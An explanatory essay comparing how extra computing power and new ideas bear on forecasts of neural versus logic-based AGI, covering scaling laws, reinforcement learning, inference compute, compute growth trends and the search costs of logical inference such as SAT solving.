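# Computing Power, Insight and the Forecast of Neural versus Logic-Based AGI

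## What are connectionist and logic-based AI, and what is being forecast?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has followed two broad approaches since the 1950s. Logic-based AI represents knowledge as explicit sentences in a formal language, and a program infers conclusions from them. Connectionist AI uses neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected arithmetical units. Each connection has a numerical weight, which a training procedure sets from examples. Logic-based AI is the central branch of symbolic AI, a wider family that also includes hand-written grammars and chess programs that search through possible moves. Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, traces symbolic AI to mathematical logic and linguistics, and connectionist AI to statistics, optimization and guesses about how the brain works.

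People forecasting when machines will match human intelligence have often treated neural and logic-based AI differently. Computing gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate. On one common view, neural networks can turn cheaper computing into ability more or less directly, while logic-based systems need new ideas whose timing nobody can predict. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

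### One small task, done both ways

Mary picks up a cup. Mary goes to the kitchen. Where is the cup?

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents twenty reading tasks of about this difficulty, one of which is the cup problem with a football instead of a cup. Adults solve this problem so easily that they don't notice they are reasoning, which makes it useful for showing what each method has to do.

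The logical approach goes back to an article that the computer scientist John McCarthy published in 1959. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined it this way: sentences of a mathematical logical language represent general knowledge about the world, the facts of the present situation and the program's goals, and the program chooses what to do by inferring which actions suit those goals. For the cup, the sentences might be:

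- Fact: Holds(Mary, cup)
- Fact: In(Mary, kitchen)
- Rule: for any person p, thing x and place l, if Holds(p, x) and In(p, l), then In(x, l)

The program searches for values that make both conditions of the rule match facts on its list. The values p = Mary, x = cup and l = kitchen work, so the program adds In(cup, kitchen) to the list. Logicians call this step modus ponens. Because the rule uses variables, it works just as well for a football in a garden.

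The story, though, reports events (picking up, going), while the two facts describe a state, so somebody also has to write rules that derive the state from the events. One such rule is that a person who picks something up holds it until they put it down. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015) prints a story from the same set of tasks in which Mary carries the football to the garden, drops it there and walks back to the kitchen. To work out that the football is still in the garden, a program needs another rule, that things stay where people leave them. Beside each answer, the story lists the numbers of the lines that support it. A logic-based program produces such a list as a by-product, because the list consists of the facts it used to derive the answer.

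A neural network gets no rules. It gets stories with questions and correct answers, perhaps a thousand of them. Software turns the words into numbers, the network combines these numbers with its weights, and out comes a score for every possible answer, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, a common measure of its error is −ln p. This is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training then adjusts every weight:

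new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The slope measures how fast the error rises as the weight rises, so subtracting it moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and most modern machine learning uses some version of it.

A minimal example that can be worked by hand has six possible places, and the correct answer is the kitchen. Each place has a single weight that serves as its score, and all six weights start at zero. Every place therefore has a probability of 1/6, and the error is ln 6, or about 1.79. With η set to 1, one update raises the kitchen's weight by 5/6 and lowers each of the others by 1/6. The probability of "kitchen" rises from 17% to 35%, and the error falls to about 1.04.

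Six weights like these can only learn to favour one place, regardless of the story. When the next story ends in the garden, the update pushes the weights back. To lower the error on both stories, the network needs many more weights, attached to the words and sensitive to their order, and enough examples to learn that an object goes wherever its holder goes.

The number of examples a network needs depends heavily on the network and on what the trainers show it. Weston and colleagues gave each method 1,000 training questions per task and counted 95% accuracy as a pass. On the football task, an LSTM, a type of network that processes text in sequence, scored 20%. Blind guessing would score about 17%, since the stories typically have six locations. A memory network, which stores the sentences and learns to pick out the relevant ones, scored 100%, and an extended version needed only 500 examples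 to pass. But the memory networks' training data also marked which sentences supported each answer.

These were small networks from 2015, and their scores matter less now than where the correct answers came from. Weston and colleagues generated the stories by simulating a world in which characters move around, pick up objects and drop them, under hand-written constraints (for example, nobody can pick up what somebody else already has). The simulation always computes the right answer, so within this world a few explicit rules do perfectly what the LSTM failed to learn from a thousand examples.

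Rules are harder to write outside the simulation. Even the simulation replaces "get" with "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and a logic-based program that reads the English needs someone to supply those equivalents, whereas a network can learn them from the examples. The rule about holding also has exceptions, since a man in the kitchen may be holding the lead of a dog that is still in the hall. Douglas points out that rules valid in all cases are very rare outside formal worlds such as chess and algebra.

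The contrast is less sharp than the worked example suggests. Douglas mentions a hypothesis that large networks learn in training to solve some problems with the same sort of rules and algorithms that a programmer would write. If that is right, the two methods differ in how the rules get into the machine and whether anyone can read them, but perhaps not so much in what the machine computes.

### What the forecasts are about

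Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated forecasts of something similar, a machine with human-comparable cognitive performance. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, calls the term AGI "imprecise and informal" in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, and his own definition emphasizes that the system can do things nobody specifically programmed or trained it to do. Some of the disagreement between forecasters is therefore about what would count as AGI.

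Compute is the amount of arithmetic a system does in training or in running, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute can grow because hardware gets cheaper or because budgets get bigger, and the two causes are easy to confuse when a trend line goes up.

The other two terms, grind and insight, come from Armstrong and Sotala. Grind is progress from applying money, labour and hardware to an existing method. Their extreme example is Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, which averages the work of many engineers. An insight is a new idea that progress requires and that more work along known lines would not reliably produce. The two can be hard to tell apart even afterwards. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* raises the possibility that people will reach AGI, look back for the key insights and find none.

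### Two questions that come apart

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument that several well-known researchers had made in some version. According to this argument, cheap hardware will have more processing power than a human brain within several decades. Somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades of that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

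Most of the problems with forecasting AGI from hardware lie in the step from hardware to software. Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts only if the forecaster has shown that AGI needs no new insights, and they found that forecasters often don't show this. Even Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for forecasting from hardware trends, writes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that having enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, but that people didn't know how to program them.

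Whether the step holds could well depend on the method. One of the two questions that bear on this is how much more each method could do with ten times as much compute and the same human ideas. If K(C, I) is the capability that a method reaches with compute C and a stock of ideas I, the comparison is between the two methods' values of K(10C, I) − K(C, I), and it does not involve dates. The strongest general systems of 2026 are neural networks, so there is evidence of how much extra compute has improved them, but not of how much the same effort would have improved logic-based AI.

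The other question is about dates, and about ideas. Let T be the date at which logic-based AGI arrives, and let A stand for the dates at which its missing ideas turn up. A standard identity in probability splits the variance of T, a measure of how spread out the possible dates are, into two parts:

Var(T) = Var(E[T | A]) + E[Var(T | A)]

The term Var(E[T | A]) is the spread that comes from not knowing when the ideas will arrive. The remainder, E[Var(T | A)], is what would still be uncertain to someone who knew those dates: budgets, staffing, hardware, engineering that overruns. The ideas question asks what share of the total belongs to the ideas. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the missing ideas arrive in either 10 or 50 years with equal probability, and that engineering then takes 10 years with a standard deviation of 5. The ideas contribute a variance of 400 and the engineering 25,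 so ideas account for about 94% of the uncertainty. (If the ideas may never arrive, the variance has no finite value, and one has to compare something like the gap between early and late percentiles.)

How much an approach to AI gains from faster computers and how predictable its arrival is are independent questions. Suppose a logic-based project needs no new ideas, only 100 million hand-written rules. A thousand people who each write 50 rules a day, 200 days a year, will finish in ten years. Faster computers would hardly help them, yet anyone could forecast the date to within a few years. Now suppose a neural network improves with every increase in compute but cannot reach AGI until someone finds a way for it to keep learning after training ends. Nobody can predict when it will reach AGI, even though it gains a great deal from faster computers. So even if logic-based AI does gain little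 from them, that does not make its arrival unpredictable.

In practice, compute and ideas interact. More compute lets researchers try more ideas, and a good idea can change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Holding ideas fixed makes it possible to measure the effect of compute alone, but ideas do not stay fixed in real research programmes.

### What "easier" can mean

People who say that neural AGI is easier than logic-based AGI may mean that it needs fewer new ideas, costs less money, will come sooner or takes less labour. The last of these is close to Douglas's explanation of recent history, in which the human effort of coding a system by hand becomes the limiting resource once there is enough computing power and data.

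These need not agree. A neural network might need few ideas and little hand-coding but still require very expensive chips and electricity. The rule-writing project above needs no ideas and only modest computers, but it takes 10,000 person-years of labour. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled roughly every year. On those figures, a task that mostly requires labour also gets cheaper, but much more slowly than one that mostly requires computation.

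An earlier arrival date is the weakest evidence about the other things being forecast, because dates depend on how much people invest in each method. A method could need less computing power and less insight than its rival and still arrive later because hardly anyone worked on it.

### Why forecasters cared

The obvious reason was timelines. A forecaster can extend the hardware trend to estimate roughly when AGI will arrive if compute is the main obstacle. But if AGI is waiting on a missing idea, the trend helps predict little beyond when hardware will stop being an obstacle.

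AGI that depends on a new idea may arrive with less warning than AGI that depends on very large amounts of compute, because spending on compute would at least be visible in the builders' budgets. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while people wait for the idea, so when it comes there may already be enough machines to run the new system widely and fast. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, says that faster hardware progress would give people less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI could reach. It adds that cheap hardware helps small projects, which would probably care less about safety.

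Another hope was that explicit reasoning would be easier to inspect. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones. Each statement in a logic-based system has a precise meaning, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the system meets its specification. In the cup example, one can read the rule, see that it fails for dogs on leads, and repair it, which nobody can do by looking at a list of weights. If the more inspectable method also takes longer to develop, cheap computing favours the system that people understand less well. MIRI suggests investing disproportionately in transparent methods for roughly this reason.

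It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain at the scale of AGI. Four rules about cups are easy to read, but a logic-based AGI would need far more. MIRI itself asks whether 100,000 logical rules would be any more transparent than a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes. It also quotes a warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate what can go wrong.

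## What does more computing power buy a neural network?

Training a neural network means repeating a short loop of arithmetic many times. More computing power can improve the network by allowing more arithmetic in each repetition or more repetitions. Researchers have measured fairly carefully how much this improves text prediction, but its effect on general intelligence is harder to measure.

### One pass through the loop

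A network with two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, is enough to show every step. Suppose its input is 2 and the correct output is 5.

In the forward pass, the first unit multiplies the input by w₁ to get h = 1, and the second multiplies h by w₂ to get the output, 3. A common measure of error for numerical answers is half the squared difference, which here is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2.

Backpropagation then finds the slope of the error for each weight, starting at the output and working backwards. The slope for the output is 3 − 5 = −2. Because the output is w₂ × h, the slope for w₂ is −2 × 1 = −2, and the slope for h is −2 × 3 = −6. Because h is w₁ times the input, the slope for w₁ is −6 × 2 = −12. Each step reuses a slope already calculated, so one backward sweep gives the slopes for all the weights, however many there are. Estimating the slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take a separate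 forward pass for each weight.

The weight update is the gradient descent rule from the previous section. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises to 0.62 and w₂ to 3.02. The output is now about 3.74, and the error has fallen from 2 to about 0.79.

Real networks have thousands of units per layer. The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers called a matrix, and the forward pass multiplies this matrix by the previous layer's outputs. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero, because without it all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer. The backward pass also uses matrix products. One gives the slopes for the weights, and another gives the slopes passed to the layer below.

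Almost all the arithmetic is of this kind. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) breaks down the work in one layer of BERT, an early transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). Matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, because many of the other operations move a lot of numbers in and out of memory while doing little arithmetic.

Matrix multiplication divides well among processors because each entry in the result is a sum that can be computed without the others. This is why graphics processors, which do the same operation on many numbers at once, suit neural networks. Large models need many such chips, and Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists four ways to split the work among them: by training examples, by pieces of each matrix, by layers, or by specialised sub-networks called experts. The chips then have to exchange results,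 and *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes this communication as an important overhead when the chips themselves are fast. Some steps also can't run in parallel, since each layer needs the output of the one below and each update needs the weights from the last.

Still, a builder can add weights, text, chips or weeks of training without changing the loop. Keeping tens of thousands of chips busy is difficult engineering, but it is what Armstrong and Sotala meant by "grind", a kind of problem that money and labour reliably solve.

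### The scaling law

The cost of all this is easy to count. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes two products where the forward pass computes one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, therefore puts the total at about six operations per weight per token:

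C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (usually called parameters), and D is the number of training tokens.

What the compute buys is the subject of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

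L is the loss, which is the −ln p error from the previous section averaged over all tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the data.

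The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing L makes the best N proportional to C raised to the power b/(a + b). If a and b are nearly equal, that power is about one half, so 100 times the compute should go into about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended putting most of any increase into size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

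The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula, as printed, did not fit them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had done much of the damage, and the fitting software had also stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, obtained:

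L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The table applies the corrected formula to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, then multiplies its compute by 100 three times.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
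|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 | 14.2% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 | 15.3% |

Every hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies the size term by 10^−0.3478, or 0.45, and the data term by 10^−0.3658, or 0.43. The terms are smaller each time, so the loss falls by 0.40, then by 0.18, then by 0.08. The last column is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right token. With unlimited size and data, it would reach 16.2%.

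The bottom rows may be unreliable because none of the models in the fit had more than about 16 billion parameters and the floor E is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, while the unrounded original constants give 1.69. That difference is nearly as large as the total improvement still possible for a model in the third row.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's basic advice, but by 2026 developers often depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run its model billions of times will prefer a smaller model with far more training, because it costs less to run.

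### Why lower loss is not general intelligence

It is hard to say what a model can do at 14.2% that it couldn't do at 11.9%, because the loss is an average over all words. Predicting most words in ordinary text requires only grammar and a sense of the topic, but a few require the kind of tracking that the cup problem in the previous section tests. Two models with the same loss could differ a good deal on those few.

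The difference may well disappear as prediction approaches perfection. To predict the next line of a correct proof reliably, a system needs something close to the ability to prove the theorem, so a perfect predictor of text would have to be extremely capable. But this argument doesn't establish how close to perfect a predictor must be, and no value of L in the formula marks the arrival of AGI. A perfect predictor of human text would also reproduce people's mistakes about as often as people make them, which is undesirable in an AGI.

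Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared compute directly with test scores instead of loss. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated roughly the best score that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, and everything after it is post-training.) On four of six benchmarks, the estimates from older models still held for newer ones with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the best score at a given level of pretraining compute kept rising, so something other than pretraining compute was improving.

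### Paying for practice

Part of the explanation is that developers found other uses for compute. One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test.

The model writes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Someone therefore has to keep supplying problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

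Returns here follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of processor time on measuring it, and found that this S-shaped formula (with the letters changed to avoid confusion with the last one) fitted well:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)ᵏ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-back problems, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that R approaches as the reinforcement-learning compute C grows. C_half is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and k sets the curve's steepness. Khatri and colleagues measured a k of about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, half of C_half gives 20% of the possible gain, twice C_half gives 80%, and ten times C_half gives 99%, so more compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

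The curve was predictable, at least on problems like those in training. In the largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the ceiling applies only to a given model and training recipe. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the compute. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That change hardly counts as a great insight, but no amount of extra compute under the old recipe would have had the same effect.

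The gains do not always spread to other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance on every other task.

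Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether such training adds abilities or mostly makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher score with one attempt per problem but a lower score with 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer kinds of solution and lost some rare ones that had occasionally worked. But on a planning task at which the original Qwen model almost always failed, the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers on that task used an approach missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add some abilities and make others more reliable, in proportions that depend on the task. It is safer for a forecaster of AGI to treat rising mathematics scores as evidence about mathematics only.

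### Paying for longer thought

The other option is to use more compute when the model runs, without changing its weights. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token requires another forward pass, about 2N operations.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of using more computing power when a model answers. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right.

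| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
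| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These rows aren't equally informative. The software budget less than doubled, so its flat result is weak evidence, whereas HealthBench stayed flat as the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the gains differed so much between models that the average is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The more interesting FrontierMath result is probably the difference between models. The two oldest levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. How much a model gains from extra thinking time seems to depend on how capable it already is.

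Longer reasoning can also stop helping or even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that two models with 32 billion parameters did best on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that gains for 19 openly available reasoning models eventually leveled off, though later on harder problems.

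In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more run-time compute. From the slopes of charts published by OpenAI, he estimated that 100 times more run-time compute typically raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to 80%, while the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more compute. Companies could afford such increases because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. But xAI's own chart suggested that reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 had already used as much compute as pretraining, and another tenfold increase would multiply the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains of this kind will have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for with every use. He doubts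 that longer reasoning should count as greater intelligence, since it gives the model more time.

Epoch AI disputed the more pessimistic parts of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It pointed out that the charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. It also argued that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so expensive abilities soon become cheaper. Both objections seem fair. Ord's 10,000 is a rule of thumb from one company's early models, and nobody outside the companies can check it against current ones. His figure for run-time compute may also be too high. It works out at 30 points for each tenfold increase, and McFadyen and colleagues' averages for mathematics and expert questions were less than half of that,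 though on harder tests and from a higher starting budget.

Some evidence suggests that models have gained more than time. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of task, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate without writing out any reasoning. This length rose from about 0.05 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 in 2026. The GPT-5.5 figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes), but even the lower end is a large improvement over GPT-3.

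### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than 800 times as much.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The points have no meaning outside the index, but the pace can be compared over time. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The fivefold trend in training compute doesn't explain a difference that large, so much of it presumably comes from the newer ways of using compute and from better methods. Like an average over tokens, an average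 over benchmarks can rise steadily while some ability that AGI would need doesn't improve.

Growth in compute has come more from larger budgets than from cheaper hardware. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The product of these rates is about 5.2, close to the fivefold total. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth. Earlier forecasters mostly expected falling prices to provide the computing power that would advance neural networks, but recent progress has depended much more on investors.

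### What could slow it down

Training text may run short. The scaling law assumes that no text is repeated, because Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on more tokens than their collection contained. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, with all its compute in pretraining and 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 58 trillion tokens, some 40 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. A smaller model trained for longer would need even more text for the same compute. If the supply stopped at 2 trillion tokens, the data term in the formula would stay at 0.066 whatever the size of the network. Making the model ten times larger would then lower the loss by 0.040, and a further tenfold increase would lower it by 0.018. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text, but people have to build checkable problems of the right difficulty for it.

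GPT-5 did interrupt the pattern in 2025. Each GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to keep this up. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, yet was better at many useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so we can say only that GPT-5 probably used less.

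Epoch AI's explanation is that spending on post-training had begun to improve performance more than the same spending on pretraining. Developers had typically spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, they could cut pretraining to roughly a tenth and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that used to take $202 million in total. OpenAI was also in a hurry, and the methods were not ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5.

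This is evidence against the view that capability simply follows the size of the final training run, but much weaker evidence against the view that compute matters. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI found that most of the company's 2024 compute went into experiments. OpenAI was using compute to look for better methods, and the method it found makes good use of more compute. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because once post-training is no longer a small part of the total cost, increasing it costs as much as increasing anything else.

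The remaining limits are electricity, time and money. The largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build. This slows growth but doesn't obviously stop it, and Epoch AI thinks present trends could continue to 2030. Longer training runs have also increased training computation by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that developers will reach that length around 2027.

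Money looks like the tighter limit. The leading companies have grown their computing power faster than the industry because others still owned most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the leaders' share to become much larger within a few years, after which they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production would be hard to speed up much further. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. If it grew only as fast as recent chip sales, about 2.5 times a year, the increase would take five years. If budgets stopped growing and compute increased only because each dollar bought more of it, the increase would take between eleven and twelve years.

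## What does more computing power buy a logic-based system?

A logic-based system uses extra compute to search through more chains of inference, or longer ones. In the worst case, the number of possible chains grows so fast with their length that a thousand times more compute barely helps. Real problems are often much easier, but mostly because of better algorithms. Logical search has so far made little use of the chips that train neural networks.

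### How the possibilities multiply

The program in the cup problem had two facts and one rule about location, so it had only one inference to make. In a town with 1,000 people, 10,000 things and 100 places, the same rule has a billion possible combinations of person, thing and place. An index lets the program skip combinations that match no facts, but many true but useless inferences remain, such as the location of every umbrella in town. To reach a conclusion several steps away, the program has to choose an inference at each step, usually with no information about which choices lead to that conclusion.

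If there are b choices at each step and the conclusion is d steps away, an exhaustive search may have to try bᵈ chains. This growth is the combinatorial explosion. A computer that can try C chains in the time available reaches a depth of log C / log b. One that is c times as fast reaches (log C + log c) / log b, so:

extra depth = log c / log b

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of steps to the depth a logic-based system can reach, although each increase takes ten times as much additional hardware as the previous one.

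In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves. A thousand times more compute therefore lets a program search about 1.9 moves deeper (log 1,000 / log 35), counting each player's move separately.

A method called alpha-beta pruning examines fewer positions than a full search and still chooses a move that is just as good. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that keeps the game even and is now considering another. If Black has a reply that wins a rook for nothing, the program can reject the second move without looking at Black's other 34 replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs only about 35^(d/2) positions to search d levels deep, instead of 35^d, as though each position had √35, or 5.9, legal moves. A thousandfold increase in computing power then adds about 3.9 levels. Real programs seem to come close to this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic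 Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate from 1991 that a chess program needs a sixfold increase in speed to search one level deeper.

Pruning also saves far more time than a thousandfold increase in speed would. At 200 million positions a second, an exhaustive search of eight levels takes about three hours, while a search with ideal alpha-beta pruning takes about 0.015 seconds.

Another standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition, or clause, in a list. Much of logical inference reduces to SAT. To prove that the cup is in the kitchen, a program can add "the cup is not in the kitchen" to its facts and rules, then show that no assignment satisfies them all.

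With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments, so b is 2, and a thousand times more compute adds about 10 variables. A program that could barely handle 50 variables by trying every assignment could then handle 60. SAT belongs to a class of problems called NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that any algorithm for these problems needs work that grows very rapidly with problem size in the worst case. Rules about an unlimited number of objects are harder still, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a conclusion follows from them.

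### Learning from dead ends

SAT solvers handle industrial formulas with millions of clauses (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026, *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*), even though by this arithmetic they should be useless beyond a few dozen variables.

The main method behind this is conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which became dominant around 2000. The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what the guess forces. If all but one of the options in a clause are false, the remaining option must be true. This step, called unit propagation, may cause other clauses to force values, and it continues until nothing more follows or some clause has no options left. In the second case, the solver traces which guesses caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier guess.

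Suppose the problem is a staff rota, and the constraints for Monday amount to this:

- If Ann and Ben both work, Cal must work.
- If Ann and Ben both work, Cal must not work.
- If Ann works and Ben doesn't, Dee must work.
- If Ann works and Ben doesn't, Dee must not work.

The solver guesses that Ann works, then guesses the shifts of 20 unrelated people, then guesses that Ben works. Propagation now requires Cal both to work and not to work. A simple backtracking solver would change its guess about Ben, run into the conflict over Dee, change the twentieth person's shift and try Ben again. It would repeat both failures for each of the more than one million combinations of the 20 shifts before changing its guess about Ann.

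After the first failure, a clause-learning solver records that Ann and Ben can't both work, and jumps straight back to the guess about Ann. The new clause means Ben must stay at home, which immediately leads to the conflict over Dee. The solver then records that Ann can't work on Monday, having failed twice instead of about two million times.

Industrial formulas usually describe circuits, programs or schedules, in which many variables depend on a few others and most parts affect only their neighbours, so a short learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments. This explanation is plausible, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, caution that there is no good theoretical understanding of what happens in practice. Difficulty is also hard to predict. Grace reproduces timings in which one formula took 41 seconds in 1994 and 0.02 seconds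 in 2001, while no solver listed from 1994 to 2008 could solve another, called c6288.

### Deep Blue

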